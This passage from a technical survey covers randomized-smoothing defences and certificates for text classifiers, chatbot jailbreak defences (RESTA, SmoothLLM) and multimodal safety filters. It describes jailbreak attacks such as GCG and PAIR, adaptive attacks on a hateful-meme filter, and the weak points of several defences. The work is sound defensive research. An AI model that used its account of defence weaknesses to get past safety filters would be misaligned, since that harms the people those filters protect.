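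*Text-CRS* therefore treats word order separately from the embeddings. It places the new word's vector at the end of the list, where it replaces padding or the last word, and records in a separate table where the word really belongs. Before classifying the text, it shuffles the words at random. If it shuffles them only within groups, it can certify changes of order up to

λ (p_A − p_B)

where λ sets the range of the shuffling. The measure is the total number of places that all the words move.

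For insertions, the method shuffles the entire text. Every order is then equally likely, so the original order doesn't matter and an insertion changes only one vector. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f to be random, so the shuffling can count as part of f. Gaussian noise then certifies robustness to the remaining change, whose size is the distance between the inserted word's vector and the one it displaced.

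The drawback is that the classifier can't use word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so it must give them the same label. This mattered little in the tests, where the classifier had to identify the topic of a news article or decide whether a review was positive. With BERT and moderate noise (σ = 0.5), the insertion method had a certified accuracy of 93.6% on news, 94.4% on product reviews and 90.8% on film reviews, all within about a percentage point of the undefended model's ordinary accuracy. At σ = 1.5, these figures fell to 91.2%, 89.0% and 84.0%.

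When trained at the highest noise level, σ = 1.5, BERT reached only 50% accuracy on film reviews, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% when Zhang, Hong and colleagues started from a model they had already trained with σ = 0.1.

These certificates are real, but the accuracy figures set no minimum radius, so an answer counts as certified even if the ball contains no other text. The neighbour estimates also use a radius of 2, which is slightly more than σ = 0.5 can certify, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives only 1.9. The highest accuracy and the largest radius therefore require different noise levels. Finally, the estimates use the distance from a word to its nearest neighbours, but the theorem uses the distance from an inserted word to whatever it displaces, which will usually be larger.

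Zhang, Hong and colleagues also tested texts that had already fooled undefended models. The insertion method correctly classified and certified 79.3% of the texts from an attack that inserts synonyms. This shows that the smoothed classifier handles these texts well, but because the ball is centred on the attacked text, it does not show that the original review's certificate covered the attack.

*Text-CRS* uses other kinds of noise, including random deletion, when the attacker is limited to one type of change. The insertion method covers all types of change in principle, because deleting or replacing a word also changes embeddings and their order.

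### Noise that improves accuracy under attack

Zhang, Yao and colleagues' method, Text-RS, adds more noise to words whose synonyms are further away. It starts with a σᵢ equal to the largest distance between word i and its k synonyms, and training can reduce this value. If an attacker replaces m words, the theorem requires

σᵢ ≥ 2√m ‖δᵢ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

for each of them, where ‖δᵢ‖ is the distance to the furthest synonym. This is the square-root rule from above, rearranged to give the noise. With two labels, p_A = 0.99 and two replacements of 0.8, it requires σᵢ of about 0.49.

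The theorem assumes that the attack doesn't change σᵢ, but in Text-RS σᵢ depends on the word, so replacing the word also changes the noise. This breaks the proof, and even a small difference could matter. If a replacement changed σᵢ by 10% in a 300-dimensional GloVe vector, a worst-case classifier could tell the two noise levels apart about 88% of the time from the length of the noise alone, even if both words had the same embedding.

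Zhang, Yao and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, not certified radii. They used 20 noisy copies per text. Even with a valid theorem, a unanimous vote of 20 copies would certify a radius of at most 0.55σ at Cohen and colleagues' confidence level.

On film reviews, five word-substitution attacks lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy from 88.8% to between 4.4% and 14.5%. With Text-RS, accuracy was 86.7% without an attack and 80.6% to 85.1% under the same attacks. Without the loss that pulls synonyms together, accuracy under attack fell to between 74.7% and 80.2%. BERT was harder to protect. Under three other attacks, its accuracy was 7.3% to 13.1% without a defence and 37.8% to 40.5% with Text-RS.

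Adding noise at test time, without any special training, raised the small network's accuracy under attack to between 62.4% and 75.0%. Some of this gain may arise because these attacks search for words that change the model's answer, which is harder when the answers vary at random.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSMI, a method that adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of three or four of the model's layers. RSMI also uses gradients to find the words to which the prediction is most sensitive, masks some of them, and combines the predictions from several noisy runs.

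Three attacks lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to an average of 8.1%. With RSMI, the average was 77.5%, and accuracy without an attack was almost unchanged at 93.0%. When RSMI was run without masking at test time, accuracy under attack was 51.0%. The noise seems to account for much of the gain, but this version was still trained on masked texts and perturbed embeddings.

Moon and colleagues averaged the model's scores in these tests instead of taking a majority vote, because a vote hides the small changes in confidence that two of the attacks use to choose words. With voting, accuracy under TextFooler, one of those two attacks, rose from 73.4% to 81.9%. In a separate test of random masking without noise, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time when the model used one masked copy and 100% when it used 50. The defence thus looked stronger when its answers were more random, although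 the extra copies should have made its predictions more reliable.

The radius printed in RSMI's theorem can't be correct. Its formula has σ in the denominator, so the radius would grow to infinity as the noise shrank to zero. The proof introduces this error when it adapts a standard result to different noise levels and gets σ where Cohen and colleagues' paper gives 1/σ. The proof also treats the hidden layers as Gaussian curves, which they aren't.

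One could still derive a valid certificate by treating everything after the first noisy layer as a random function f. The certificate would cover a ball of vectors at that layer, so certifying the text itself would also require proving how far a change to the text can move those vectors. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked text may fall outside the ball, and they describe their validation as empirical.

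### Noise on a chatbot's prompt

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) applies embedding noise to chatbots in a defence called RESTA. It makes ten noisy copies of the user's prompt and leaves the system prompt unchanged. The model predicts the next token of the reply from each copy, and RESTA appends the most common prediction to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model completes the reply from the original prompt. The idea is that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

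Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise moves an embedding in every direction, while "hard directional" noise changes only its length, in the hope of preserving its meaning. Of the other two, one emphasises the embedding's own direction and the other excludes it. The table shows the best published trade-offs for two models. The character version uses the same voting method but changes random characters in the prompt instead of moving embeddings.

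| Model and attack | Defence | Attack success (%) | Answer quality (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | None | 94 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | Character noise | 44 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | None | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | Character noise | 63.4 | 46.1 | 32.3 |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
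| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | None | 69 | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| | Character noise | 0 | 50.5 | 34.2 |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.05 | 0 | 48.9 | 36.8 |

(Answer quality is the share of comparisons won against stored replies from Vicuna-13B. The Vicuna rows for RESTA use hard directional noise, and the Llama row uses noise at right angles to the embedding.)

Embedding noise clearly beat character noise on Vicuna, but it also made the model less useful, by an amount that depends on the measure. At σ = 0.8, answer quality fell by about 4 points, while the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed fell by almost 16 points. The GCG result matters less because a simple perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt and rejected fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The filter was of little use against PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary text.

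Values of σ are not comparable between noise types. Ordinary Gaussian noise reduced GCG's success from near its original level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas hard directional noise needed σ from 0.2 to 1.2 for the same reduction. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 coordinates, so ordinary noise with σ = 0.01 to 0.04 moves a vector a total distance of about 0.7 to 2.9. By that measure, the two kinds of noise are similar in size.

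RESTA has no certificate, and several parts of its design rule out the usual proof. It votes only on the opening of the reply, so the attacked prompt can influence the rest directly. With only ten copies, even a unanimous vote would give a bound on p_A of 0.501, which certifies a radius of 0.003σ. Even 100,000 unanimous copies with ordinary noise of σ = 0.04 would certify a radius of only 0.15, whereas a typical token embedding in R1-Llama has a length of about 1.3.

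Hard directional noise could not give a certificate with any number of copies, because it moves each embedding only along the line through zero and the original vector. If two tokens have embeddings that point in different directions, their noisy copies lie on different lines, which meet only at zero. A worst-case classifier could always distinguish them, so replacing one token with the other could not be certified. Yet this noise had the best trade-off against PAIR, probably because it disturbs the prompt's meaning less.

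The evidence for RESTA is thus entirely empirical, and it comes from stored prompts that attackers had optimised against undefended models. Hase and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who could optimise a prompt to work on many noisy copies at once, for example by averaging the gradient over them.

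## Smoothing text by masking, replacing or deleting tokens

A certificate in embedding space covers a ball of vectors, and the defender then has to work out which texts lie inside it. The defender can avoid this step by masking, replacing or deleting random tokens in each noisy copy, because the certified radius is then a number of changed tokens. This noise is discrete, so the Gaussian formula no longer applies, but the argument behind it still works.

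### The worst classifier as a knapsack problem

As before, the defender knows only the clean probability p_A and looks for the classifier that has this p_A and does worst after the attack. Lee and colleagues solved this problem for discrete noise in 2019. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, by Chen and colleagues, restates the solution as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves packing a bag with items that can be cut into pieces. Each possible noisy copy z is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original text, p(z | x), and its value is its probability under the attacked text, p(z | x′). The worst classifier answers A on copies whose weights add up to p_A and whose total value is as low as possible, since that total is A's share of the vote after the attack.

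As in the Gaussian proof, a greedy rule finds this classifier. It takes the copies in ascending order of the likelihood ratio p(z | x′) / p(z | x) until their weights add up to p_A.

In a toy case with four possible noisy copies, the probabilities might be:

| Noisy copy | Probability under the original text | Probability under the attacked text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
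| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

If p_A = 0.9, the rule takes copies 1, 2 and 3, and A keeps at least 0.55 of the vote. If p_A = 0.8, it takes copies 1 and 2 and half of copy 3, so A is guaranteed only 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40 of the vote. This is less than half, so the majority vote can't be certified.

Taking half of copy 3 means the classifier answers A on that copy half the time, or gives A a score of 0.5 there. A classifier that always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same copy can't do this. To reach a clean probability of at least 0.8, it must answer A on copies 1, 2 and 3, or on a set that gives a higher guarantee, so the guarantee rises to 0.55. Chen and colleagues give an exact algorithm for this stricter problem, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. All their reported certificates use the fractional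 version.

The half-used copy also shows why there is no simple formula like the Gaussian one. Under Gaussian noise the ratio varies continuously, so exactly one cutoff gives a clean probability of p_A, and Φ⁻¹ finds it. Under token noise, many copies share the same ratio, and the cutoff usually falls within one of these groups. The guarantee is then piecewise linear in p_A, and the slope of each piece equals one of the ratios. To find the certified radius, the defender increases the number of changed tokens, d, until the guarantee drops below the threshold.

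Ties also make the calculation feasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far too many noisy copies to list, but we can group copies with the same ratio. If the noise affects each token independently, the unchanged positions cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the d positions the attacker changed. For the masking and substitution noise below, all attacked texts with d changes produce the same groups, whichever positions and tokens the attacker chooses, so one calculation covers them all.

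### Masking

Masking noise replaces each token with a blank symbol with probability b. Suppose an attacker has changed d tokens. A noisy copy of the original text shows the original token in at least one of those positions with probability 1 − bᵈ. The attacked text can't produce such a copy, so the ratio of the copy's probability under the attacked text to its probability under the original is 0. All d positions are blank with probability bᵈ, in which case both texts produce the copy with the same probability and the ratio is 1.

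The worst classifier spends as much of p_A as possible on copies with a ratio of 0, which contribute nothing after the attack. This leaves

P(A under attack) ≥ p_A − (1 − bᵈ)

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative. For a majority vote with p_A = 0.99, bᵈ must exceed 0.51. At b = 0.9, six changes leave A with at least 52.1% of the vote and seven with only 46.8%, so the certified radius is six. At b = 0.25, a single change could reduce A's share to 24%, so there is no certificate.

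| Masking rate | Words left visible out of 40, on average | Radius at p_A = 0.75 | Radius at p_A = 0.90 | Radius at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 95% | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

A majority-vote certificate thus requires the classifier to work with less than half of the text. Higher rates allow larger radii but leave the classifier fewer words, which tends to lower p_A. Greater agreement among the copies helps much less than it does with Gaussian noise. Even if every copy receives the label A, the guaranteed probability of A after d changes is only bᵈ, so at b = 0.9 a unanimous vote certifies only six changes.

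RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, masks a fixed share of the words instead of deciding for each word separately. If a text has n words and s of them stay visible, the chance that all d changed words are hidden is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. This fraction takes the place of bᵈ. For a 40-word text with four visible words and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.573 for five changes and 0.507 for six, so the radius is five instead of six.

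Zeng and colleagues reported certificates for over half of the texts in AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic. The certificates cover replacing any five words with any others, which suits topic classification because several words in a text usually indicate the same topic.

### Replacing tokens at random

Substitution noise replaces each token with probability b, choosing uniformly among the other V − 1 tokens in the vocabulary. Each particular replacement therefore has probability a = b/(V − 1). With V = 5 and b = 0.4, a is 0.1, and a single changed position gives three groups of copies:

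| Token in the noisy copy | Probability under the original text | Probability under the attacked text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| One of the three unrelated tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

For p_A = 0.95, the greedy rule selects all copies with the original or an unrelated token and half of those with the attacker's token. A's guaranteed share is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.35 for masking at the same rate.

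With d changes, let i be the number of changed positions at which the noisy copy differs from the original text, and j the number at which it differs from the attacked text. The ratio is then

(a / (1 − b))^(j − i)

For six changes, this gives 28 groups of copies with only 13 different ratios, which a computer can sort immediately.

When p_A = 1, substitution noise behaves like Gaussian noise, in that no number of replacements can change the vote. Substitution can turn any text into any other text of the same length, so a classifier that answers A on every possible noisy copy answers A on all texts of that length. Masking gives no such guarantee, because the classifier might fail on copies that show the attacker's token, and masking the original text never produces those copies.

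With a realistic vocabulary, this advantage nearly disappears. For V = 50,257 and b = 0.4, the chance of randomly producing the attacker's token is about 0.000008. At p_A = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.35001, almost the same as with masking. It rises noticeably only if p_A exceeds 0.999992, but even if the classifier gives all of 100,000 copies the same label, that shows only that p_A is above 0.99993 at Cohen and colleagues' confidence level.

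Chen and colleagues prove that masking and substitution become equivalent as the vocabulary grows, because a random token from a huge vocabulary carries as little information as a blank. They also prove that substitution has at least as large a radius as masking when p_A and b are the same for both and b is at most 1 − 1/V. The proof turns masked copies into substituted ones without using the original text, by filling the blanks with random tokens and re-drawing some of the visible ones. Masked copies therefore make it at least as easy for a classifier to distinguish the original text from the attacked one, so the worst case under masking is at least as bad.

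They then calculated both radii for 12 combinations of p_A and b, with V = 50,257 and a threshold of 0.000046 instead of 0.5. The radii differed in only one case, where substitution certified two changes and masking certified one. With such a low threshold, even b = 0.25 certifies three changes at p_A = 0.99.

In practice, p_A usually differs between the two kinds of noise. A blank marks a missing word, whereas a random word may mislead the classifier, so substitution can have the smaller radius despite the theorem.

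### Noise drawn from synonym lists

Random replacement destroys much of a text's meaning. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, instead replaces each word with a random choice from its list of synonyms, which includes the word itself. The certificate covers only attackers who also choose synonyms. If the lists contain no opposites, the certificate for "The film was good" correctly excludes "The film was bad".

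Chen and colleagues point out that this noise has the same two ratios as masking. If a noisy copy contains a synonym of the original word that is not also a synonym of the attacker's word, its ratio is 0. If both lists contain it, the ratio is 1, assuming that the lists are equally long. Let q₁, …, q_d be the share of synonyms that each changed word has in common with its replacement. Then

P(A under attack) ≥ p_A − (1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_d)

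With an overlap of 90%, this formula is the same as the masking formula at b = 0.9, so p_A = 0.99 again certifies six changes. But every noisy copy is a complete sentence made of near-synonyms, rather than a sentence missing nine words out of ten. If two words have identical lists, q = 1 and swapping them has no effect on the noisy copies.

WordDP, a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues, also covers synonym substitutions but uses differential privacy, the source of Lecuyer and colleagues' early certificate for images. Differential privacy limits how much a change to the input can affect the distribution of a random output. In the terms used here, every likelihood ratio must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The attack can then divide A's probability by at most e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by at most e^ε, so A still wins if

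p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B

For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this holds for ε up to 2.30. The privacy condition is stricter than necessary with only two labels, since the runner-up's probability can't exceed 0.01 · e^ε, which stays below a half until ε reaches 3.91. The condition gives a lower limit because it allows A's probability to fall without requiring the runner-up's to rise by the same amount.

### Deleting tokens to cover insertions

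All the certificates above compare two texts position by position, so a single inserted word can void them. Deletion noise avoids this problem by removing each token with probability b and closing the gaps, so a noisy copy does not show where words were deleted. If an attacker turns "the film was good" into "the film was really good", every noisy copy in which "really" is deleted is also a possible copy of the original.

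Huang and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as RS-Del, for tasks with two labels, and applied it to malware detection. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it to text classification with any number of labels. Suppose an attacked text has k_ins inserted tokens, k_del missing tokens and k_sub replaced ones. Then

P(A under attack) ≥ b^(k_ins − k_del) · (p_A − 1 + b^(k_sub + k_del))

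The bracketed expression is the masking bound applied to the original tokens that the attacker deleted or replaced. The factor in front is the likelihood ratio of the copies that both texts can produce. It is no longer 1 because the noise has to delete k_ins extra tokens from the attacked text and k_del fewer of the others.

With two labels, p_A = 0.99 and b = 0.9, the certificate covers up to six replacements, six insertions or 37 deletions. For an attacker who may mix all three, the radius is six. Masking gives the same radius with the same p_A and b, and the two formulas are in fact identical:

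R = ⌊ log(1.5 − p_A) / log b ⌋

Deletion noise thus extends the guarantee from replacements to all edits without reducing its radius, as long as the classifier performs equally well with deleted and masked words.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets, using RoBERTa as the classifier. They trained it on noisy texts and estimated each radius from 4,000 noisy copies of the text, at 95% confidence. The table shows the best of three noise rates for each dataset.

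| Dataset | Average words | Noise rate | Undefended accuracy (%) | RanMASK accuracy (%) | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy (%) | CERT-ED median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8 | 93.9 | 2 | 93.3 | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5 | 86.9 | 2 | 88.3 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0 | 97.7 | 6 | 97.8 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2 | 97.9 | 6 | 98.3 | 6 |
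| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2 | 90.1 | 7 | 92.1 | 8 |

At a noise rate of 90%, neither method can certify more than six changes. At least half of the texts in SpamAssassin and LUN reached this limit, so the noise rate restricted their radii more than the classifier did. The radii for film reviews were far below it, probably because their labels can depend on a few words. On AG News, the noise rate of 80% allows at most three changes, so this run could not have matched the five words that Zeng and colleagues reported.

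At the same radius, CERT-ED gives a broader guarantee than RanMASK, because RanMASK's six changes must all be replacements, while CERT-ED's can be any edits. On LUN, the median CERT-ED certificate covers at least 2,700 times as many texts as RanMASK's. CERT-ED was also about three times faster. Under ten attacks on each dataset, it was more accurate than RanMASK in 38 of 50 cases, but its results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words, which RanMASK's certificate does not cover.

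The comparison by Huang and colleagues leaves out *Text-CRS*, which shuffles word order and adds noise to embeddings. They calculated that its certificates guarantee an edit distance of 0 for any text of more than two words.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 20-word text keeps about two words, while a 460-word text keeps 46 and could probably lose more. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length n:

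b(n) = max(b_min, 1 − k/n)

Above a certain length, the classifier therefore sees about k words on average, however long the text is. They chose k so that a text of average length has the rate b_min. With b_min = 0.9 and an average of 230 words, k is 23. A 460-word text has a deletion rate of 0.95, which raises its largest possible radius from 6 to 13. The minimum rate keeps short texts from losing their certificates.

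Noise that depends on the input can invalidate a certificate, as it did for Text-RS, where replacing a word also changed the amount of noise. Here an insertion or deletion slightly changes the rate for the whole text, so a copy's likelihood ratio now depends on how many tokens it keeps. The proof accounts for this by grouping copies by that number and solving another knapsack problem. The rate depends only on length, so the algorithm doesn't have to examine individual attacked texts. For each possible radius, it checks every combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts that adds up to that radius.

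The researchers also tested AdaptDel+, which groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Across four datasets, the two methods raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, and accuracy without an attack fell by at most two points compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK. The improvement was largest for long texts, while results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

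They also report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. In a text of a few hundred words, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million, so this gain amounts to only about five more edits. Most of the additional texts are also meaningless.

### What CluCERT's certificate covers

The method in *CluCERT* aims to make the noisy copies more meaningful, and works with chatbots that the defender can reach only through queries. It has four steps:

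1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks random words in this shortened input and fills each gap with a synonym, taken from the WordNet dictionary or from nearby word embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the noisy copies by meaning, and the method discards all but the largest group.
4. The chatbot labels the remaining copies, and the method calculates a radius from the votes.

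The paper's condition for certifying d changes is

p_A − p_B > 2γ · (1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s))

This is RanMASK's bound with an additional factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reflects how stable the predictions are after the gaps are filled. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, and γ = 0 would certify any number of changes.

The radius counts changes to the shortened input, not to the text the user submitted. Changing one word of the original may change how the language model ranks the others, which could replace several words in the shortened version. A radius of three therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same after three changes to the original text, or even after one.

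The proof also has a gap that affects the shortened input. It assumes that two texts give identical noisy copies whenever the noise hides all the words in which they differ. This is true if the hidden words are left blank or filled in using only the visible words, but the method replaces them with synonyms. If the original word is "good" and the attacker's is "bad", the first might become "great" and the second "awful", so the attack still affects the copies. SAFER's proof accounts for this by measuring how much the synonym lists overlap, but this condition includes no such measurement.

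The paper proves that clustering does not shrink the radius if it raises the probability of the correct label. However, the underlying bound applies to the vote of all the copies and doesn't limit how much an attack can change the vote within the largest cluster. If one cluster contains 51% of the copies and another 49%, an attack that affects a few copies could make the second cluster the largest, and the vote would then count the copies in that cluster instead.

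The reported radii are thus better understood as scores for stability under random synonyms. On ChatGPT-3.5, the average radius for AG News was 3.51, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened inputs. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it was 1.16, compared with 0.80 for RanMASK. Without clustering, the averages were 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the improvement came from filling the gaps with synonyms.

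CluCERT did help in tests against actual attacks, which don't depend on the proof. On Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK. CluCERT was also 6.8 times faster than an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps.

### Changing an image and a text together

An attacker can change both the image and the text given to a model that reads both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre et al., ICML 2026) certifies predictions against such combined changes. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and token noise to the text, and the certificate covers up to d changed tokens together with an image change of L2 norm up to r.

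Separate certificates for the image and the text cannot be combined to claim both radii at once. Each certificate holds only if the other input stays the same, and each allows A's share of the vote to fall almost to a half. With p_A = 0.99, masking 90% of the tokens certifies the prediction against changes to six tokens, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 certifies an image radius of 1.16. But changing six tokens may reduce A's share to 52.1%, and a small change to the image could then remove its majority.

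The certificates can be applied in turn, starting the Gaussian formula from the 52.1% that the text certificate guarantees. This is valid but gives an image radius of only 0.03 for six tokens. The joint calculation gives a radius of 0.26 for six tokens and 0.86 for three.

The joint calculation does better because it finds the worst classifier for both changes at once. The text and image noise are independent, so the likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the text ratio γ₁ and the image ratio γ₂. A pair with ratios of 10 and 0.01 has a joint ratio of 0.1, so the greedy rule takes it before a pair whose ratios are both 0.5, which has a joint ratio of 0.25. Separate cutoffs for text and image could not reproduce this order.

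Gaussian noise also removes the ties. Many noisy texts may share the same γ₁, but γ₂ varies continuously and spreads each group over a continuous range of joint ratios. The clean probability of all pairs with a joint ratio of at most t is

F(t) = Σ p(z₁ | x₁) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · log(t/γ₁(z₁)) )

where the sum runs over the noisy texts z₁. F rises smoothly, so for r > 0 exactly one cutoff t gives F(t) = p_A, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. A's guaranteed share after the attack is the same sum with p(z₁ | x₁′) in place of p(z₁ | x₁) and r/σ subtracted inside Φ. If the attacker leaves the text alone, this reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula. As σ grows with r fixed, F approaches the staircase of the discrete knapsack.

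Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels a picture and its text as safe or unsafe. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 pairs that the filter labeled unsafe only when the picture and text were combined. They averaged the radii over 100 of these pairs for which at least one method gave a certificate. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text, and the noise affected only those positions, so the filter would need the position where the original text ended.

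| Method | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint method's image radius of 3.76 allows only one added token, so its two figures can't be combined into a single guarantee. With the largest number of added tokens certified for each pair, the average image radius was 3.21.

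These radii are large mainly because the smoothed filter labels an input unsafe if its unsafe probability exceeds 0.0046%, instead of 50%. At σ = 1, the lower threshold alone adds 3.91 to every image-only radius. In an adaptive attack on 20 pairs, the smoothed probability of a safe verdict reached only about 90%, even with four tokens more than the certificate allowed. The attack needed more than 99.995% to get past the filter.

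The researchers also compared their method with MMCert, which keeps a random subset of the words and image patches. With half of each kept, they found no certifiable pairs, because the noise often removes either the word or the part of the picture that makes the combination hateful. But the average unsafe probability was 12%, thousands of times the threshold for the joint method, so the test of MMCert appears to have been much stricter.

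If the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers an average of only 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. The noise must then be applied to the whole text, which lowered the smoothed filter's accuracy to about 33% at the tested replacement rate of 25%. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the noise was limited to the added tokens. Changing one or two words is also often enough to make a hateful combination harmless, and the filter's output should then change.

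## Smoothing defences for chatbots and safety filters

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so it can give many noisy copies of an input the same label. A chatbot writes text, and ten refusals may be worded in ten different ways. If every distinct reply counted as its own label, hardly any two copies would get the same label, and no label would have a majority. A guarantee for a chatbot therefore needs a yes-or-no question about its output or about the prompt.

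### Choosing the question

Chen and colleagues, who treated certification as a knapsack problem, describe three such questions. The first is whether a safety detector, a model that screens prompts, classifies the prompt as harmful. The second is whether the reply begins with "Sure". GCG and similar attacks often target such an opening, but this check gives no protection against attacks that target a different one. The third, and most general, is whether a judge model rates the whole reply as safe.

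The required threshold largely determines which of these a defender can certify. Under masking noise at rate b, even a unanimous vote guarantees a probability of only bᵈ after d changed tokens. At b = 0.25, this is 0.25 after one change and about 0.06 after two. To rule out "Sure", Chen and colleagues require the probability of any other opening to stay above 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,257 tokens, this threshold is 0.99998, so a single change voids the guarantee. For a judged reply, two changes would leave a guarantee of safety only 6% of the time, which would be of little use. A detector can use a much lower threshold, because its operator can block a prompt when only a tiny share of the noisy copies look harmful. All of Chen and colleagues' reported certificates are therefore for detectors.

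### Noise on the picture and a judge for the reply

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* certifies judged replies, but only against changes to a picture. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the picture and leaves the text prompt alone. The model answers once for each noisy picture, and a judge model labels each answer harmful or harmless. The vision-language model and the judge together form a classifier with two labels, so Cohen and colleagues' radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies unchanged. The same method works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands. For open-ended answers, the judge can group replies with the same meaning under one label.

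The judge will sometimes be wrong. If it mislabels a share ε of the replies, and q is the lower bound on the share it labels harmless, the corrected bound is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. The correction raises the bound because most replies are harmless, so the judge wrongly flags more harmless replies than it wrongly passes harmful ones. According to the paper, q is itself a safe bound whenever the error rate is below a half. This is true only if the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. Suppose 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge passes 40% of those but never flags a harmless one. It then labels 64% of the replies harmless, so the method would certify that most replies are harmless when only 40% are.

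The paper also estimates how much radius a defender loses by using fewer copies. If p_A is mostly above 0.7, n copies give on average a share of about

1 − 1.64 z/√n

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 at the confidence level used. This is 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In tests on the open model LLaVA 1.6 with harmful prompts and σ = 0.5, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000. Because the copies can run in parallel, 100 took 2.8 seconds on four A100 GPUs, compared with about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000. One prompt received no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy pictures. An attacker who rewrites the text prompt is outside the guarantee altogether.

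### SmoothLLM's vote

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds noise to the text. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents it as a randomized defence against jailbreaks, and it is the character-noise method that Hase and colleagues compared with noise on prompt embeddings. It has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each, either at scattered positions or in one continuous patch.
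2. Send every copy to the chatbot.
3. Have a judge mark each reply as jailbroken or not, and take the majority verdict.
4. Return one of the replies that match this verdict.

Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a single noisy copy. The copies are independent, so the number that resist the attack follows a binomial distribution. The defence holds if at least half of them resist, which has probability

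P(defence holds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With N = 5, at least three copies must resist. If each copy resists with probability α = 0.8, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five resist are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the defence holds with probability 0.94. If α = 0.3, it holds with probability only 0.16. With 15 copies, the first probability rises to 0.996 and the second falls to 0.05. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so adding copies helps only if α is above a half.

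### The "k-unstable" premise

The formula is ordinary probability theory, and the guarantee depends on how α is obtained. Robey and colleagues assumed that the attack is a block of characters added to a harmful request, and that the block is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of the block's characters are changed. The chance of changing at least k of them can then be calculated by counting.

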